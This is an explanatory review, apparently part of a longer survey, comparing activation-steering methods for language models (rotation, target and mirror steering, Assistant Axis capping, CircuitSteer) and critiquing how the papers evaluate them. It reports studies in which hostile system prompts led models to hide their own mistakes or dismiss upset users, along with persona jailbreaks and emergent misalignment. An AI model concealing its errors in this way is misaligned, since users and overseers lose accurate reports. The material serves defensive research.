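Adding a constant vector affects every token, including those that need no correction. Some methods keep the addition but make it smaller or more precise by steering only the style modulation heads, adapting the number of steered layers to each prompt, removing sensitive directions from the vector, or training the change into the weights with LoRRA. Other methods change the operation: they rotate the activation, move it to a target value, or stop it from falling below a minimum. Another approach adds vectors at several layers and tries to make them compatible with one another.

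### Rotating the activation

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) rotates an activation instead of adding a vector to it. It uses a plane defined by two perpendicular unit vectors. The first, $b_1$, is the concept direction, and the second, $b_2$, captures how the concept direction varies between layers. The method rotates the part of the activation in this plane by an angle $\theta$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

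Suppose the plane of rotation covers the first two numbers of the activation (−3, 4, 12), and the first number measures honesty. A quarter turn clockwise gives (4, 3, 12). The honesty value rises from −3 to 4, while the activation's length stays at 13. The third number, which might hold the topic of the question, still makes up 12/13 (92%) of the length. Adding 30 to the first number instead would give (27, 4, 12), and the topic's share would fall to 40%. Rotation therefore avoids diluting the prompt's content, at least at the layer where it acts.

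Dang and Ngo say that an earlier rotation method, Angular Steering, damages text because it doesn't preserve length. They give its formula as

$$h' = h - \text{proj}(h) + \lVert \text{proj}(h) \rVert\,(\cos\theta\, b_1 + \sin\theta\, b_2)$$

where $\text{proj}(h)$ is the part of the activation inside the plane. The formula replaces this part with an arrow of the same length at a fixed heading. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total length can't change, so the claim is wrong for the formula as printed. The table applies both methods to two activations, with a quarter turn clockwise for rotation and a heading of zero for Angular Steering. Every activation in it has length 13.

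| Original | Rotation | Angular Steering |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4, 12) | (4, 3, 12) | (5, 0, 12) |
| (4, 3, 12) | (3, −4, 12) | (5, 0, 12) |

They argue that Angular Steering should leave activations unchanged at an angle of zero but doesn't. This is true, but the formula changes only the activations' direction. Their length could change only if the software departs from the formula, for example because the two directions that define the rotation plane aren't exactly perpendicular.

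Angular Steering points every activation in the same direction within the plane, which erases any information in their original directions. Rotating every activation by the same angle preserves the angles between them, but a half turn that makes a dishonest activation honest also makes an honest one dishonest.

The other part of the method chooses which layers to steer:

1. Compute a difference in means at every layer.
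2. Pick the one that is most similar, on average, to those of all the layers, and use it as the concept direction everywhere.
3. At each layer, score the averages of the two classes along this direction.
4. Steer only the layers where one average is positive and the other is negative.

The method steers a layer if its honest and dishonest averages are 2 and −1.5, but not if they are 0.3 and 0.1, since the concept has barely appeared there. It would also skip a layer with averages of 42 and 38, even if the two classes never overlapped, because both averages are above zero, and zero isn't always the boundary between the classes.

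Dang and Ngo tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters at 36 steering angles around the full circle. With their method, perplexity never rose above 2.0, the level they treat as a sign of breakdown. Two versions of Angular Steering often exceeded it, especially in small models. Text with low perplexity can still be repetitive, but their method also did well on a compression test that detects repetition.

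Qwen2.5-3B scored 88% on 100 school maths problems, both without steering and with the new method. It scored 85% with adaptive Angular Steering and 0% with plain addition. On Gemma-2-2B, the new method lowered the score from 70% to 69%, while adaptive Angular Steering lowered it to 8%.

These tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so they provide no figure for a safety improvement. Dang and Ngo report that the method needs both its rotation and its choice of layers. Since both rotation formulas preserve length, the benefit of their formula probably comes from something else, such as keeping apart activations that point in different directions.

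### Steering towards a target value

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to restore good behaviour in models with hostile system prompts. One kind of prompt instructed the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and another instructed it to be dismissive towards upset users.

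For each trait, they trained a logistic regression on 50 scenarios, which gave a direction and a boundary between good and bad activations. Logistic regression had produced a poor steering direction for utility, but here its direction was close to the difference in means. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.94 to 0.99, except for honesty in Qwen, where it was 0.80.

They compared three ways of using the direction $\hat v$, which has length 1. Let $\rho$ be an activation's score along it, $m$ the boundary, $\Delta\mu$ the gap between the averages of the two classes, and $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ the average and standard deviation of the good examples. The fixed method changes every token:

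$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\mu\,\hat v$$

The target and mirror methods act only on tokens with $\rho < m$. The target method moves them all to one score, while the mirror method moves each token further the worse its score is:

$$h' = h + (\mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+ - \rho)\,\hat v, \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

Suppose honest activations average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest ones average 0, and the boundary is 2.

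| Score before steering | Fixed, α = 1 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 5.8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Only the fixed method changes the token that was already honest. The mirror method barely moves the one just below the boundary.

The honesty settings were much stronger. The target method used an α of 36, which in this example would move tokens to a score of 22. The mirror method used an α of 4, which would move a score of 0 to 16. The standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, so 36 is less extreme than it sounds. Still, both methods do more than return an activation to its usual value.

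A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on the trait and on coherence. Each cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score, for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B.

| | Honesty, Llama | Honesty, Qwen | Compassion, Llama | Compassion, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 93 / 95 | 94 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 83 / 95 |
| Hostile prompt | 24 / 94 | 31 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 20 / 91 |
| + fixed | 75 / 89 | 80 / 93 | 78 / 87 | 71 / 95 |
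| + target | 77 / 87 | 66 / 92 | 75 / 91 | 77 / 95 |
| + mirror | 62 / 89 | 54 / 93 | 71 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour. Recovering honesty depended heavily on steering the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, the fixed method's honesty score on Llama fell from 75 to 38. Steering the prompt probably weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to answer.

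The coherence scores do not reflect the large drop in MMLU accuracy that steering can cause. Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. Honesty steering lowered this by about 13 points with the fixed method and 16 with the target method, but only 3 with the mirror method. The target method did so badly because many ordinary tokens in Llama fall below the honesty boundary, so it pushed them as if they were dishonest. In Qwen, the target method lowered the score by only about 0.6 points.

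Over ten turns of conversation, the share of repeated four-word phrases within a single compassionate answer from Llama rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed method. The share rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method.

The honesty vector also worked outside the original scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. In a version of the game Among Us, where hidden impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to honesty rather than worse play, because they say neither method measurably reduces ability. But the target method had lowered this model's MMLU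 score by 16 points with the same vector, so the mirror method's result is more convincing.

### Capping activations along one axis

A model can also drift away from its usual helpful character during a conversation. To measure this drift, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant. They subtracted the average activation during full role-play from the average when the model answered normally, and the difference is the Assistant Axis. Coding and practical questions kept models near the normal end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own experience often moved them away from it.

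Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum score, $\tau$, along this axis. With $v$ for the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h^\top v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose the axis is (1, 0) and the minimum is 3. The activation (5, 2) has a score of 5, which is above the minimum, so it stays as it is. The activation (1, 2) has a score of 1, so it becomes (3, 2). Capping raises a low score only to the minimum, while the target method can push it far past the boundary.

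Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of scores from 912,000 normal and role-play answers, which they report is also roughly the average score of normal answers. Because scores vary around that average, capping probably changes many ordinary tokens slightly, even when the model hasn't drifted.

Capping had little useful effect unless it covered several layers at once. The best settings used 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that gave the models a persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

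This is a substantial gain with little apparent loss. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum based on scores from these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. They also didn't score coherence directly, and Izawa and colleagues' persona experiments showed that benchmark scores can stay steady while freely written text becomes incoherent.

The example conversations, at least, are readable. In one, a user becomes convinced that they are uncovering a new kind of mind and mentions that their family is worried. Without capping, Qwen tells the user they are a pioneer. With capping, it answers more cautiously and nudges the user towards healthier behaviour. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages both times, so the example doesn't show how the user would have responded to the capped model.

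The minimum also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums set from English text don't transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. Suppose the English minimum is 10, but normal answers in another language average 7. Capping would then raise a typical token by 3 even though the answer is normal. In a language where normal answers average 14, the model could drift 4 below that average before capping had any effect.

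### Aligning vectors across layers

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, use sparse autoencoders to find features that fit together across layers. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is the direction it contributes to the activation when it is active. To reduce toxicity, for example, they take these steps:

1. Link a feature at one chosen layer to a feature at the next if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
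2. Calculate how much more often each link appears in toxic prompts than in harmless ones. A link found in 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.30.
3. Keep up to 30 of the highest-scoring links.
4. At each layer, average the decoder directions of the linked features, and subtract a multiple of the result while the model runs.

A similarity of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so "aligned" features can still be almost at right angles. The rule still excludes opposing features and most unrelated ones, since two random directions in a model like Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

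Saadatinia and colleagues steered four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the method on two datasets for toxicity, one for anger and one for sycophancy. The table shows results for one of the toxicity datasets and for sycophancy. Each cell gives the drop in the average probability of the unwanted behaviour, then the perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value. A dash means no tested setting reduced the average probability by at least 0.02 while keeping this multiple between 0.01 and 1.5.

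| Method | Toxicity, Gemma | Sycophancy, Gemma | Toxicity, Llama | Sycophancy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.053 / 1.27 | – | 0.110 / 0.80 | 0.202 / 1.16 |
| Difference in means, several layers | 0.070 / 0.95 | – | 0.114 / 0.83 | – |
| Selected attention heads | 0.119 / 1.12 | – | – | 0.356 / 1.03 |
| CircuitSteer | 0.113 / 1.32 | 0.057 / 1.04 | 0.128 / 0.51 | 0.156 / 1.37 |

CircuitSteer was the only one of nine methods with an acceptable result in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Its effect was the largest in three combinations and not statistically distinguishable from zero in one.

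The lower limit on perplexity is a problem because it allows text with one hundredth of the normal perplexity. In one test at a high steering strength, CircuitSteer's perplexity on Llama was 6 to 10% of the unsteered value. If the unsteered value were 15, that would be 0.9 to 1.5. Perplexity can't fall below 1, and an earlier example of looping text scored about 1.4. The steered text may therefore have been repetitive, but a few bizarre unsteered answers could also have produced the low ratio by inflating the baseline average. Saadatinia and colleagues set the limits after a judging model and people had examined the outputs, but such low values need a separate check for repetition.

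Steering reduced performance on other tasks only slightly. At the same high strength, MMLU scores fell by about 3 points on both models, and GSM8K scores by about 2. Gemma's median perplexity on harmless prompts rose from 27.5 to 30.4, whereas steering a single layer with a difference in means raised it to at least 41.8.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

Steering with a strength of zero leaves the text unchanged, so good text quality is not evidence of successful steering unless the behaviour has also changed. A fair test must match the methods on either behaviour or text quality and then compare them on the other, as it must when comparing one steered layer with many.

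None of these four projects consistently compared text quality at equal behavioural effect. Lu and colleagues mainly compared capped models with unsteered ones. Dang and Ngo compared benchmark scores at the angle where each method changed behaviour most, so the methods with the worst scores might have done better at a gentler setting. Herbster and colleagues chose the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence, and Saadatinia and colleagues chose the largest effect within their perplexity limits. Setting a minimum for quality is reasonable, but it misses damage that the chosen measure doesn't detect, such as the drop in MMLU scores.

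Some of Herbster and colleagues' results for Llama happen to show effects similar enough to compare. The last row comes from a further experiment in which the system prompt told the model to be abusive. That row also includes how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's, where 50% means no loss of quality.

| Trait | Method | Trait score | Coherence | Other cost |
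|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Fixed | 75 | 89 | MMLU −13 |
| | Target | 77 | 87 | MMLU −16 |
| Compassion | Fixed | 78 | 87 | MMLU −7 |
| | Target | 75 | 91 | MMLU −4 |
| Non-toxicity | Fixed | 85 | 91 | Preferred 6% of the time |
| | Target | 83 | 94 | Preferred 44–51% of the time |

The target method has a clear advantage for non-toxicity, although the preference test used a slightly later steering layer than the trait scores did. It has a small advantage for compassion and none for honesty. Steering towards honesty with the mirror method lowered the MMLU score by only 3 points, but the honesty score was also 13 points lower than with the fixed method. A weaker push with the fixed method might have preserved as much ability.

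CircuitSteer's advantage is also less clear when the difference in means steers only one layer. When both methods steered the same four layers of Gemma at the same strength, CircuitSteer reduced toxicity by 0.086 with 0.92 times the normal perplexity, while the difference in means reduced it by 0.101 with 6.37 times the normal perplexity. But the difference in means achieved the same 0.101 reduction with one layer, at 1.31 times the normal perplexity. Steering the other three layers raised perplexity without reducing toxicity further, so the four-layer comparison used much stronger steering than the difference in means needed.

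The same steering strength can change a model's activations by different amounts, because the vectors can differ in length. If a CircuitSteer vector is the average of nine perpendicular directions of length 1, its length is a third. A difference-in-means vector can be much longer. When Saadatinia and colleagues tried other strengths at the same four layers, the difference in means reduced toxicity by 0.232 within the perplexity limits, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113 in the main test. But only one of its six non-zero strengths stayed within the limits for toxicity, and none did for sycophancy. CircuitSteer is therefore easier to tune, but these results don't show that it preserves text quality better when both methods change behaviour equally.

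Steering several layers doesn't always work better than steering one. In a test on Llama, CircuitSteer reduced sycophancy by 0.128 when it steered several layers, with perplexity at 1.49 times its normal level. A version limited to one layer reduced sycophancy by 0.193, with perplexity at 1.04 times normal.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Herbster and colleagues got their best honesty result without steering. With only an honest system prompt, Llama scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence, better than any steering method achieved against the hostile prompt. A developer who controls the system prompt should therefore try changing it first. Steering is more useful when someone else writes the prompt, or when the problem comes from training.

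The honesty vector helped a Llama model that had become emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The target method raised the model's honesty on MASK from 46.2% to 79.4%. It was less effective against the wider misalignment, reducing the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%. That share had been zero before the fine-tuning.

Herbster and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which prompting or fine-tuning worked better than steering. They attribute much of the gap to poor training data and a poor choice of layer. Their steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% for steering in one of those studies. However, they didn't test fine-tuning, so it may still work better than steering.

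In Saadatinia and colleagues' tests, prompting reduced sycophancy on Llama more than CircuitSteer did and raised perplexity less. Prompting mostly failed on Gemma, but that was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The one prompt the paper includes asks only for a polite, professional tone, which has little to do with sycophancy. LoReFT, a method that trains a small adjustment to the activations, had an acceptable result in only one of the eight combinations, where it reduced toxicity about as much as CircuitSteer but with higher perplexity. The comparison used only one LoReFT configuration, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

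### A choice between two settings

Suppose a developer wants a customer-service model to admit its mistakes. Setting A adds a constant vector, and setting B moves low-scoring tokens to a target. At their default strengths, A scores 80 for honesty and 80 for coherence, while B scores 60 for honesty and 92 for coherence. B seems to preserve the text better, but it also changes the behaviour less.

The developer therefore runs both at several strengths and estimates the coherence of each at the same honesty score. For example, if A's coherence is 84 when its honesty is 75, and 76 when its honesty is 85, a reasonable estimate of its coherence at an honesty of 80 is also 80, halfway between the two coherence scores.

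| Honesty | Coherence with A | Coherence with B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (no steering) | 95 | 95 |
| 60 | 94 | 92 |
| 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 80 | 80 | 88 |

At an honesty score of 60, A's text quality is slightly better than B's, so B's apparent advantage came from steering less. At a score of 80, B's text quality is 8 points higher. If the product needs an honesty score of 80, the developer should raise B's steering strength instead of using A.

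Before choosing setting B, the developer needs to check the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, because coherence scores can miss a loss of ability. Suppose that at an honesty score of 80, B reduces this accuracy from 82% to 66%. If that is too large a loss, the developer could accept an honesty score of 70, where both settings have a coherence score of 90, and choose the one that reduces accuracy less.
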